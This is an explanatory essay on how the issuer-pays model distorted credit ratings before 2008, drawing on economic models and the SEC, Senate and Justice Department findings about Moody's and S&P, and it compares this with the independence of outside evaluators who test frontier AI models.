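# Credit rating agencies, the issuer-pays conflict and the independence of AI auditors

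## How credit ratings and AI evaluations are paid for

A credit rating agency is a company that publishes opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business worldwide. Since about 1970, the companies and governments that sell bonds have paid for the ratings, which is known as the issuer-pays model. In the years before 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to large numbers of mortgage securities that then failed, and critics have since blamed this model in part. A similar arrangement has developed in artificial intelligence. Companies that build the most capable AI models ask outside organisations to test them, and those organisations depend on the companies, to varying degrees, for fees, access to the models or permission to publish.

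### What a letter grade means

Bond buyers lend money to the issuer and want to know how likely they are to be repaid. Banks and large insurers can often work this out themselves, but smaller institutions and most individuals cannot, so they turn to third parties. White (2013) points out in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that a trustworthy outside opinion also helps sound borrowers by distinguishing them from weak ones.

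S&P's scale runs from AAA, for an "extremely strong capacity" to meet commitments, down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative, or "junk". S&P grades the probability of default, while Moody's also considers how much the lender would lose in a default. White groups Fitch with Moody's. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, group it with S&P for ordinary corporate debt and with Moody's for mortgage securities.

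The agencies publish default rates for each letter grade and build them into their models, although they insist that the letters only rank borrowers from safer to riskier. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces the ten-year default rates that Fitch used for corporate bonds, which are 0.19 percent at AAA, 3.74 percent at BBB, 10.18 percent at BB+ and 27.67 percent at B. The ten investment grades all fit between annual default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 percent, so assigning them requires a striking degree of precision.

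Bad ratings are also hard to catch because investment-grade borrowers rarely default. Moody's found that they defaulted at a rate of 0.073 percent a year between 1983 and 2006, or about seven in every ten thousand. Ashcraft and Schuermann ask whether eleven defaults in every ten thousand the next year would mean the ratings were wrong or just bad luck, which is hard to tell at such low rates.

### How a pool of risky loans yields a AAA bond

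A structured security is a bond backed by a pool of loans and divided into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. S&P stated in 2007 that a AAA rating on such a security should mean the same credit quality as a AAA on a corporate bond. Bradshaw (2021) writes in *Credit Rating Agencies* that Moody's held that triple-A debt should survive the equivalent of the Great Depression.

Coval and colleagues explain the method with three bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. The arranger pools the bonds and sells three $1 claims against them. The junior claim fails if any bond defaults, the middle claim if at least two do, and the senior claim only if all three do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The middle claim fails 2.8 percent of the time and the junior claim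 27.1 percent.

If the 10 percent is a ten-year figure, each bond on its own would earn BB+, the highest junk rating, by Fitch's rates. The senior claim, at 0.1 percent, is below the 0.19 percent that corresponds to AAA. The arranger achieves this by setting who loses first, without improving any of the loans.

The result now depends on the estimate. The table uses the same three bonds but changes the facts about them. Each grade comes from Fitch's ten-year rates.

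| What is true of the three bonds | Senior claim fails | Grade it deserves | Middle claim fails | Grade it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% default, independently (the rater's estimate) | 0.1% | AAA | 2.8% | BBB+ |
| 20% default, independently | 0.8% | AA | 10.4% | BB |
| 10% default, always together | 10% | BB+ | 10% | BB+ |
| 20% default, always together | 20% | B+ | 20% | B+ |

A rater who assumed the top row when the bottom row was true would have given a AAA rating to a claim with a one-in-five chance of failing. Doubling only the default rate lowers the senior claim's rating by just one letter, though it pushes the middle claim into junk. The larger danger is that loans fail together, as mortgages from the same region and year tend to do when house prices fall. Agencies that had spent decades rating one company at a time had never needed to estimate how likely loans were to fail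 together.

Repackaging makes the error worse. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent probability of defaulting within five years, and built a new security from the middle tranches of all 40 pools. The new security's middle tranche rated AAA. When they raised the default probability to 7.5 percent, the underlying bonds stayed in the BB range, but that tranche fell to the bottom of investment grade. At 10 percent, it lost half its expected payoff and fell below the lowest rating. Many mortgage securities sold before the crisis were repackaged this way.

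In 2006 an arranger securitised a pool of subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit histories, from the lender New Century. S&P and Moody's both gave their top grade to the senior tranches, which made up 79 percent of the pool, and they agreed on the grade of every tranche below. The BBB tranche was protected against losses of up to 3.9 percent of the pool, plus whatever surplus interest the loans earned. By August 2007 Ashcraft and Schuermann could project lifetime losses of about 8.6 percent, and roughly double that on harsher assumptions. They describe the agencies' models as open to both honest and dishonest errors, and say investors lacked the means to judge them, which is why it matters who paid the agencies.

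### From selling manuals to charging issuers

For the first sixty years, investors paid for credit ratings. John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, in a manual that graded dozens of railroad bonds, and sold it to people who bought such bonds. Poor's, Standard Statistics (the two merged in 1941) and Fitch had entered the business on the same terms by 1924. This subscriber-pays model worked at a time when companies disclosed little about their finances.

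In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Banks therefore had to consult the ratings, and other traders had reason to as well, because the ratings now determined what banks could buy. State insurance regulators adopted similar rules over the next decades.

S&P decided in 1968 to charge towns and other municipal borrowers for their ratings. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, Moody's and Fitch switched to issuer fees in 1970, and S&P followed a few years later. Bond buyers could then see the ratings for free. White says nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons for the change, but economists and lawyers have offered several.

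The most familiar explanation for why the agencies began charging issuers instead of investors is copying. A rating is hard to keep from people who have not paid for it, and by the late 1960s high-speed photocopiers were spreading through offices. According to news reports of the time, the agencies were struggling to raise enough money from subscribers. White's other explanation is that regulations kept many banks and insurers from buying unrated bonds. Issuers therefore needed a rating to sell their debt, and the agencies may have noticed that they could charge for it. The two explanations are compatible, since copying would explain why the agencies stopped relying on investors and the regulations would explain why they expected issuers to pay.

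Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, adds access to private information as a reason for issuers to pay. When the agencies worked from public documents, their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk, and issuers who hired an agency would give it access to their private records. This is the weakest of the three arguments about who should pay, because an issuer can share its records without paying the agency, and an agency can accept a fee and learn little. But the combination of fee and access has lasted, and it also appears in AI evaluation.

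In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds, and needed to specify whose ratings counted. It created a category, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), and immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Banking, insurance and pension regulators adopted the term, and in the early 1990s the SEC applied it to money-market funds too. The SEC later acknowledged that it had never defined the term. In the 25 years after 1975 it admitted only four more firms, all of which disappeared in mergers, so by the end of 2000 only the original three remained. Congress imposed a formal application process in 2006.

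Legal scholars call the result a "regulatory license" because an agency sells access to a market as well as an opinion. Issuers need that access even if they doubt the opinion. This weakens the usual check on a bad adviser, which is that customers stop buying the advice.

By 2011, issuers paid for 99 percent of outstanding NRSRO ratings, according to figures Bush cites. Fees were highest for structured products, which were the most delicate to rate. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of face value for ordinary debt and up to 12 for structured products. A $500 million issue would therefore cost up to $212,500 to rate as ordinary debt and up to $600,000 as a structured product. In 2006, Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products and 32 percent from corporate bonds.

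### Choosing, paying and leaving

When a *New York Times* reporter asked in 1968 whether fees from issuers might create a conflict of interest, an S&P vice president, Brenton Harries, said they would not. The conflict arises because the firm under assessment chooses the assessor, pays it, and can hire a different one next time. Bush points out that the agency works for investors, but legally its contract is with the issuer.

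Paying a rater gives a company little leverage if it can neither choose the rater nor leave. A company that had to pay a fixed levy for an inspector chosen by someone else could complain about the verdict but could not seek a more favorable one elsewhere. The power to leave matters most when a company needs repeated ratings, because the rater can then lose far more than the fee for the current one.

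Agencies can also put pressure on issuers. White notes that one might threaten to publish an unfavourable rating that nobody had ordered unless the issuer hired it. He finds no noticeable case in the 1980s and 1990s, however, of an agency giving in to an issuer, and the agencies were known for being tough. Their defenders credited the value of a good reputation and rules that kept analysts' pay separate from the revenue their clients brought in. Whether those restraints held as the sums involved grew is an empirical question.

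Under issuer-pays, raters can inflate grades by shading their opinions, and issuers can inflate them by rating shopping. Writers often confuse the two. Rating shopping means asking several raters for an opinion and buying only the most favourable one, which can inflate grades even when every rater is honest. Suppose three raters are each equally likely, independently of one another, to rate one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low. An issuer who sees all three opinions and publishes the best one will end up with an inflated grade 19 times in 27, or about 70 percent of the time.

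Rating catering means that the rater softens its own verdict to win or keep the client. This can happen with only one rater and one issuer. Forcing issuers to disclose every preliminary opinion would expose rating shopping, but it would not reveal that a rater had already softened its opinion. In practice, shopping probably encourages catering, since an agency that keeps losing work to more generous rivals learns to soften its ratings.

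### Outside testers of AI models

*Frontier AI* usually means the most capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Its staff might check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, try to get past the safeguards against such misuse, or look for behaviour the developer did not intend. In the stricter sense of the word, an auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer's claims against a standard. METR and Apollo Research are well-known private evaluators, and the British and American governments have their own testing bodies.

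Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that reports tests and safety findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that these cards frequently cite outside results, some of which rest on information that the public cannot see. A reader of a system card is therefore in a similar position to a bond buyer reading a sales document that includes a credit rating. In both cases, the company with the strongest interest in a good result arranged for the evaluation, or at least decided to include it.

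A hospital or government department that wants to use a model rarely has the staff to test it, and much of what matters, such as how the company trained the model or protects it from theft, is confidential. Insurers have trouble pricing the risk, and some have excluded harms from AI altogether. Regulators need to know whether promised safeguards exist, and members of the public bear the consequences of failures in systems they may never have chosen to use. Careful developers also benefit from a credible outside assessment, as sound borrowers do, because without one a careless rival can make the same claims while spending less.

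According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. They also report that outside testers usually get access through individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for evaluators and would gain from a bigger market for audits, so some caution is warranted about how much good they expect from auditing. There is less reason to doubt their account of the contracts, since it describes the weakness of their own position.

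AI evaluations are only partly comparable to credit ratings. Bond defaults are public and dated, so over enough years the defaults among the bonds an agency rated can be counted. AI evaluators have no common grading scale, and a danger they miss may come to light only after it has caused harm, or never. An evaluator can also lose more than money, because the developer can withhold access to the model. The question is what the record of credit ratings gives reason to expect of evaluators in that position, and which changes in who chooses them, pays them and controls their access would make their verdicts more reliable.

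## Economic models of ratings bought by the rated firm

After the mortgage securities failed, the agencies were accused of deliberate leniency. They replied that flattering clients would have put their reputations at too much risk, because nobody pays for a rating that investors have stopped believing. Economists have since modeled this argument and shown when it holds and when it fails. The models' assumptions are explicit, so it is possible to ask which of them would hold for an AI evaluator.

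### When a flattering verdict pays

Suppose an agency earns a fee *f* for a favourable verdict and nothing for an unfavourable one. It has examined a bond and privately thinks the bond is bad. If it inflates the rating, it collects the fee. With probability *p* someone later finds out, and the agency loses future business worth *V*. An agency that cares only about money will inflate when

*f* > *p* × *V*

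Suppose an agency earns a $0.5 million fee by inflating a rating and would lose future business worth $20 million if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the expected loss is $0.4 million, so inflating is more profitable than honesty. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $1 million and honesty is more profitable. The break-even chance is 2.5 percent. A small difference in the chance of discovery can therefore decide whether a reputation worth forty times the fee keeps the agency honest.

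The chance of discovery, *p*, is low because the bond has to default and investors then have to conclude that the agency knew better, when it might only have been unlucky. The difficulty of telling a bad rating from a bad year, which Ashcraft and Schuermann describe, lowers *p*. An honest agency can also lose more than one fee. If a disappointed issuer would take its next three deals elsewhere as well, honesty costs the agency $2 million, and the chance of discovery has to exceed 10 percent before honesty pays.

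An AI evaluator can easily face the same temptation. A favorable report may get it access to the developer's next model, which could be worth more to it than the fee. The penalty for losing credibility is harder to apply to AI evaluators. Investors punish a discredited agency by refusing to pay extra for the bonds it rates, and issuers then have no reason to hire it. A developer whose evaluator has lost the public's confidence may sell as many subscriptions as before. In that case *V* is small, and even the certainty of being caught would do little to keep the evaluator honest.

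### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

As the earlier example of three raters showed, rating shopping can inflate grades even when every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assumed that every agency gives an unbiased forecast of a bond's value and that the issuer can shop among the forecasts.

The resulting bias is easy to calculate if the raters' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Two such errors differ by 1.13σ on average. With three raters, the gaps between the three pairs always add up to twice the distance between the lowest and highest ratings, so that distance averages 1.69σ. Errors are as likely to be high as low, so the highest rating is on average half that distance above the truth, or about 0.85σ. The table converts this into notches, the single steps on a rating scale.

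| Forecasts the issuer collects | Average overstatement when σ is half a notch | Average overstatement when σ is two notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.3 notches | 1.1 notches |
| 3 | 0.4 notches | 1.7 notches |
| 5 | 0.6 notches | 2.3 notches |

Complex products are dangerous because of the gap between the last two columns. Issuer-pays was already decades old, and until shortly before the crisis upgrades were more common than downgrades, so Skreta and Veldkamp looked for a change that could have made the old incentive start to matter. They proposed that products had become more complex. Agencies rating a simple bond reach nearly the same view, so the issuer has little to gain by shopping for a rating. Honest analysts can disagree widely about a pool of unfamiliar mortgages cut into tranches, and the bias grows in proportion to their disagreement.

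The calculation assumes that the raters make independent errors. Raters that use the same data and similar methods share much of their error. When three-quarters of the error variance is shared, the bias from shopping falls by half, but the shared error remains in every rating and comparing the ratings cannot reveal it. S&P and Moody's agreed on every tranche of the New Century deal and both were too generous, so shopping between the two cannot explain the inflated ratings.

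Skreta and Veldkamp's result also depends on investors failing to allow for the selection of published ratings. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* drops that assumption. An investor who knows that an issuer approached three agencies and published one opinion can mark the bond down, or assume the worst about the two unpublished opinions. Hiding an opinion then gains the issuer nothing. When investors reason this way, disclosing which agencies the issuer contacted can eliminate the bias. If the contacts are secret, the bias returns, because investors cannot distinguish an issuer that asked one agency from one that asked three.

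The assumption that raters disagree probably holds better for AI evaluation than it did for mortgage ratings, because evaluators may differ even over what to test. A developer that controls publication can also quote only the reassuring tests from a single evaluator, so it may have many more results to choose from than there are evaluators. Someone reading two outside results in a system card cannot correct for this selection without knowing how many the developer asked for.

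### Trusting buyers and boom years

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model both ratings shopping and deliberate rating inflation. A bond is equally likely to be good or bad. Good bonds never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency announces its fee, examines the bond and receives a signal that is right more often than not. It shows its report to the issuer, who pays only if it chooses to publish the report. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take a published rating at face value. As trusting investors, Bolton and colleagues have in mind people such as pension fund managers, whose pay may depend very little on how their investments perform.

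No issuer pays to publish a bad report, so the agency faces the inequality above. The chance that a lie is discovered is the chance that the agency's bad signal was right, multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. If those are 90 and 30 percent, the agency risks exposure 27 percent of the time, far above the 2.5 percent break-even point calculated earlier. The risk is this high because the model assumes that investors can tell, after any default, whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues themselves call "somewhat extreme". With the same $0.5 million fee and $20 million of future business, inflating ratings would be profitable if investors recognised fewer than about one in eleven of the lies that ended in default.

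The agency inflates a rating when the fee it can charge exceeds the expected cost of being exposed. An issuer with a good rating can sell two units of the bond to each trusting investor at a high price. Without a rating, it sells one unit to every investor at an ordinary price, so it will pay the agency at most the difference in revenue. Suppose the high-priced sale would bring in $20 million if every investor were trusting, and the ordinary sale $6 million. If 40 percent of investors are trusting, the high-priced sale brings in $8 million, and the inflated rating is worth $2 million to the issuer. If 80 percent are trusting, the sale brings in $16 million, and the rating is worth $10 million. If exposure would cost the agency $5 million on average, it stays honest in the first market and inflates in the second.

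In a boom, both sides of the inequality shift toward inflated ratings. Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to be trusting, because checking seems less worthwhile, and a bad bond to be less likely to default soon. They get a similar result when they let the agency's reputation depend on its future profits. In a two-period version, the agency always inflates in the last period, since it has no future profits to protect, and inflates in the first if future profits count for less than present ones. An agency near the end of a boom is in roughly that position. An issuer that brings repeat business or larger deals also has more influence over the agency. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the business.

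More competition does not fix this. Suppose two honest agencies each judge a bad bond correctly 80 percent of the time. The issuer then has a 36 percent chance of getting at least one good report, compared with 20 percent if there is only one agency. In the model, a market with one honest agency therefore works better than a market with two. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, and an agency that inflates, with or without a rival, serves investors worse than having no agencies. The result depends on there being a substantial number of trusting investors, because without them issuers would not shop for ratings.

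An issuer who gets a bad report can also restructure the product. In Bolton and colleagues' model, it moves just enough risk into a junior tranche, which it keeps, for the senior tranche to qualify for a good rating. They treat this as pure waste, because its only purpose is to sell more to trusting investors. An AI evaluation, by contrast, can lead to real improvements. Brundage and colleagues describe government testers finding problems that developers then fixed before release, which made the AI models safer. The comparison with issuers does hold if a developer trains its AI model to pass one particular test without reducing the underlying danger.

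Paying the agency up front, whatever it concludes, removes its reason to inflate the rating. The issuer can still withhold an unfavorable rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require publication of every rating an issuer pays for. But if nobody can observe how carefully the agency works, an agency that has already been paid has no reason to be careful, and an issuer who expected this would not hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore conclude that someone must also supervise the agencies' methods.

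The economic models' assumption that readers trust ratings is the easiest to accept for AI, because a hospital that cannot test an AI model must take its system card more or less at face value. But the assumption that defaults are visible fails, because a danger that an evaluator missed may never come to light.

### Reputation as something to spend

Bolton and colleagues fix the value of the agency's reputation in advance for most of their analysis, whereas Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let it build up over time. In their model, investors do not know whether the agency always tells the truth or does so only when it is profitable. As investors' confidence in the agency grows, it can charge more for a high rating.

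Mathis and colleagues find that reputation restrains a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax, and it inflates ratings with certainty once its reputation is good enough. An agency with a strong reputation can charge the most for an inflated rating and gains little from another accurate one. It may therefore rate honestly for years until its good record makes inflation profitable.

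The simple inequality shows how an agency's other income discourages it from inflating ratings. Suppose that, if exposed, the agency would lose 20 future complex deals at the same fee *f* and $20 million of ordinary business. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, it inflates when *f* > 0.02 × (20*f* + $20 million), or when the fee is above about $0.67 million. If the ordinary business is worth $50 million, that threshold rises to about $1.67 million. Higher fees on complex products raise the gain from inflating faster than they raise the expected penalty, while ordinary business raises only the penalty. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation depends on conditions outside the agency, including the expected number of defaults and the competition for analysts.

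*Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) surveys later models that found other ways reputation can fail to keep ratings truthful. In one, a rater is unsure of its own information and wants to look accurate. If nearly everyone expects a bond to be sound, the rater ignores its own evidence and agrees, because that is safest. In another, a newcomer must reach a certain level of reputation within a limited time or go out of business. Jeon and Lovo found that such a firm cannot credibly promise truthful ratings, and in equilibrium the public never learns whether its information was any good.

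Both findings are worrying for AI evaluation, where many evaluators are young organisations using untried methods. When a developer and most observers expect a new model to be safe, an evaluator that finds an ambiguous warning sign has a reason to leave it out. Mathis and colleagues' condition on outside income is easier to satisfy, because an evaluator funded mainly by grants, or a large firm with many other clients, has more to lose, provided that exposure would drive those funders or clients away.

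Agencies can also build a reputation by issuing ratings that firms did not request. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2011) found that unfavourable unsolicited ratings show investors that the agency resists the temptation to inflate ratings. They also make the threat that White describes credible, which lets the agency charge higher fees. An AI evaluator can do something similar with a model that is on sale to the public, but it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release or to examine internal records.

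### When the rules require a rating

In the models so far, a rating is worth buying only because someone believes it. Frank Partnoy (1999) attacked that premise in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* with the regulatory licence argument, which holds that an agency can sell access to regulated buyers for as long as it has its official status, even if its ratings are inaccurate. In the inequality, exposure then destroys only the part of *V* that depends on trust. If four-fifths of the $20 million comes from the licence, the agency risks only $4 million, and the chance of discovery needed to keep it honest rises from 2.5 percent to 12.5 percent.

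Partnoy's account also predicts a race to the bottom, because agencies selling much the same licence can compete only on price and leniency. Jeon and Lovo note in its favour that the big agencies remained very powerful after the crisis wrecked their reputations. They also cite evidence against the race to the bottom, and conclude that the licence view and the older reputation view are each partly right.

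*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) models the argument with investors who have rational expectations, so none are naive. Without rating-based rules, issuer-pays can sustain itself and agencies generally publish informative ratings. If a regulator gives an advantage to highly rated bonds, for example by letting banks hold less capital against them, ratings in the model may become more or less informative, but the volume of highly rated securities always increases. If the advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and sells inflated ratings.

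If the top grade brings a large enough regulatory advantage, a rating agency can earn more by giving it to every bond than by screening. In a simplified example, half of all bonds are good, careful screening costs the agency $0.1 million a bond, and proof that a bond is good is worth $0.6 million to its issuer. The top grade also brings a regulatory advantage worth $0.3 million. An agency that screens can sell the grade to half the issuers for $0.9 million, so after costs it earns $0.35 million per bond examined. Giving every bond the top grade without screening earns only $0.3 million per bond. If the regulatory advantage rises to $1 million, screening earns $0.7 million per bond and giving every bond the top grade earns $1 million. Buyers then pay for the grade because of the regulatory advantage, even though they know it doesn't show whether a bond is good.

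Stricter quality requirements for investors can increase rating inflation. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) finds this effect in a model where an agency both helps to design securities and rates them, and some investors may buy only above a minimum quality. However, Jeon and Lovo allow one case where rating-based rules help even if the ratings contain no new information, because the rules can stop a manager from gambling with insured deposits. After the crisis, Congress instead told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules.

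Whether AI evaluators end up in this position depends on how lawmakers write the rules. A law that only orders developers to commission an outside evaluation creates demand for evaluations, including poor ones, but a law that rewards a pass with something like permission to sell or protection from lawsuits fits the model's assumption much more closely. The more valuable the reward, the less a developer needs anyone to believe the certificate. Mandatory evaluation could therefore weaken the one restraint on a private evaluator, the risk that people stop believing its certificates.

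### Who should pay

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, examined whether investors should pay for ratings instead of the rated firm. They compared ratings ordered by the firm, by investors, and by a hypothetical planner seeking the best result for everyone together. In their model, the quality of a rating depends on the agency's effort, which nobody can observe. Rating errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, and in both cases they are larger than they should be. But investors overuse ratings compared with the firm or the planner.

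The result depends on the agency's effort being hidden, because a flat fee then gives it no reason to work carefully. Suppose careful work costs the agency $0.1 million and raises its chance of a correct verdict from 70 to 90 percent. It will do that work only if a correct verdict pays at least $0.5 million more than a wrong one, since a 20-point increase in the chance of earning $0.5 million is worth $0.1 million. Somebody has to fund that difference and be able to tell later which verdicts were correct. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that even the best pay structure makes the agency slow to acknowledge mistakes.

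Issuer-pays is more defensible than its reputation suggests. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that it is efficient if regulators can force disclosure. Investor-pays is also efficient if it can overcome free-riding, in which investors read ratings that someone else has bought. Otherwise the market produces too little information. Their result suggests that who controls publication matters more than who pays.

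*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) starts from the fact that firm-paid ratings have survived decades of criticism. A 2025 draft by Sahuguet and a co-author argues that they survive because a single rating, paid for by the issuer and used by the whole market, gives the firm's managers the strongest motive to work at raising its value. Investors who pay privately instead want information that gives them an advantage over other traders. The agency prefers to sell directly to investors when markets are very liquid or the firm's insiders take a long view.

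The first half of this literature applies well to AI. An evaluator's effort is hard to observe, and a model's customers would free-ride on one another's evaluations as bondholders do, so a subscriber-pays market for AI evaluation is unlikely to raise enough money by itself. But AI evaluation lacks a later event that would show which verdicts were correct, so there is nothing to tie a bonus to unless a second team repeats a sample of the tests and compares the results.

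### When the firm controls what the rater sees

In most of these models, the rater forms its opinion without interference, and the problem arises when it decides what to report. *Credit Ratings* (Cohn, Rajan and Strobl, 2016) instead models an issuer that can manipulate the information the agency receives. Better screening lowers the issuer's chance of a high rating but makes that rating more valuable, because investors know it is harder to get.

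Those two effects give the issuer opposing incentives. When manipulation is moderately costly, better screening can lead to more of it, because a high rating is worth more. The agency anticipates this and so has less reason to improve its screening. Cohn and colleagues suggest that strategic disclosure by issuers may have contributed to the recent failures of ratings. If so, part of the inflation arose before any analyst had formed a view.

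This may be the assumption in these models that best fits AI evaluation. An issuer could distort the loan files, but outsiders could still check them against house prices and unemployment figures. A pre-release evaluator depends on the developer for the model version it tests, the time it has, and any internal records it reads. If manipulation has a small cost for the developer, an evaluator's growing reputation for rigour will also give the developer a stronger reason to choose carefully what the evaluator sees.

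## What investigators found in the rating agencies' files

Between 2007 and 2017, four sets of investigators looked for direct evidence that people at the rating agencies had inflated ratings for profit. Economic models can show only that an agency would profit from doing so. The investigators used legal powers that academic researchers lack to read the agencies' emails, minutes and memos, and to question many of the people who wrote them.

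### Four inquiries and their powers

SEC examiners were the first to investigate, and in July 2008 they reported shortcomings in the rating process at every firm they had examined. The SEC's chairman said that short-staffed firms had cut corners. A 2006 law let the examiners inspect the agencies' records and check whether each agency followed its own procedures, but it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of rating methods, so the SEC could not order an agency to replace a bad model.

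In 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis and let it subpoena documents and witnesses. The commission could refer suspected crimes to prosecutors but could not charge or fine anyone. In its January 2011 report, it concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. Six of its ten members endorsed the report. The other four, all Republican appointees, dissented, but three of them also listed credit rating failures among the causes.

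The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had similar powers, concentrated on Moody's and S&P. It held more than 100 interviews and depositions for its wider inquiry into the crisis. Its final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (April 2011), reproduces many of the internal emails that later accounts rely on.

Unlike the commission and the subcommittee, the Justice Department could sue for penalties. Attorney General Holder said it began investigating S&P in November 2009, and it sued in 2013. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also withdrew its allegation that the government had sued to punish it for downgrading US debt. In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million, of which $437.5 million was a federal penalty and the rest went to 21 states and the District.

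Each company agreed to a detailed statement of facts, but neither admitted breaking the law, and Moody's (2017) stressed that its settlement contained no finding of any violation. No court decided whether either had committed fraud. The agreed statements are the strongest evidence because each company's lawyers had strong reason to contest the wording. Testimony from former employees calls for more caution, since some had left on bad terms.

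### How many top grades failed

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are repackaged securities, between 2000 and 2007. By the commission's count, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities in those years. In 2006 it gave that grade to about 30 of them every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of that year's top-graded securities.

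*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a worse figure because it covers only subprime securities. The agencies eventually downgraded to junk more than 90 percent of the AAA-rated subprime securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

A downgrade records a change in the agency's opinion and does not prove that the investor lost money. In the New Century deal, losses had to exceed 21 percent of the pool before they reached the top-rated tranches, and even under the harsher projection they would reach only about 17 percent. Such a bond might repay in full after losing its top rating and much of its market price. The rating was still wrong, because a bond that is supposed to survive another Great Depression should have a margin of far more than four percentage points.

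Volume had grown quickly. The subcommittee's hearing exhibits, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), include these counts of the deals each agency rated:

| | Mortgage deals, 2002 | Mortgage deals, 2006 | CDOs, 2002 | CDOs, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | about 700 | over 1,600 | about 80 | over 340 |
| Moody's | over 500 | over 1,200 | about 45 | over 360 |

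Moody's most complicated product grew eightfold in four years. The company's revenue from structured products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the commission.

### From a sales target to a rating

The clearest evidence of fee pressure concerns the models that produced the grades. S&P used a program called CDO Evaluator to work out how much protection each tranche needed. In 2004 the head of its global CDO group wanted the next version to have little effect on deals built from junk-rated assets, where S&P feared losing business, and to improve results for investment-grade deals by two or three notches, to win market share. By his own account, he and a colleague pushed back against a senior analyst's proposed changes because they expected them to lose S&P business. S&P accepted all this in its settlement, in the Justice Department's *Annex 1* (2015). It never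 adopted the analyst's table of default rates.

In May 2004 S&P lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's because it had asked for a cushion against losses at least 10 percent higher than its rival's. Six analysts had worked on the deal through a national holiday. One employee wrote that S&P had to deal with the gap before the next deals. The employee feared losing those deals as well as this fee, and under the earlier inequality, honest ratings are expensive for an agency that expects such losses.

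S&P's separate model for mortgage pools was also due for replacement. Frank Parisi, a research director, wrote in March 2005 that S&P could have released the new version months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage" the subprime and near-prime numbers to preserve market share. Tests had shown for some time that several of the lower grades needed more protection. Parisi later warned colleagues that bending criteria to win deals put the whole S&P franchise at risk, the same concern for reputation that was supposed to restrain the agencies.

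S&P also delayed version 3 of CDO Evaluator, its model for rating CDOs. It had planned to release the new version after July 11, 2005 and showed it to investment banks beforehand. One bank replied that S&P would lose its advantage on deals made of lower-rated assets and gain nothing elsewhere. On July 20 the managing director in charge reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the launch while it looked for ways to deal with such results. She also mentioned the bank's remark about missed business.

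Once the new model arrived, banks asked to avoid it. A Citigroup banker wrote in February 2006 that he would comply if his deal passed and ask for an exception if it failed. That August, a Morgan Stanley banker wanted a period when he could use either model, as S&P had allowed before. The S&P manager objected, but reminded the banker how often he had accommodated him on tight deals. Letting a client choose between models allows rating shopping within a single agency. S&P analysts also thought Bear Stearns had assumed too high a recovery on a group of 40-year mortgages, but they let three deals close that month and left the problem for later ones.

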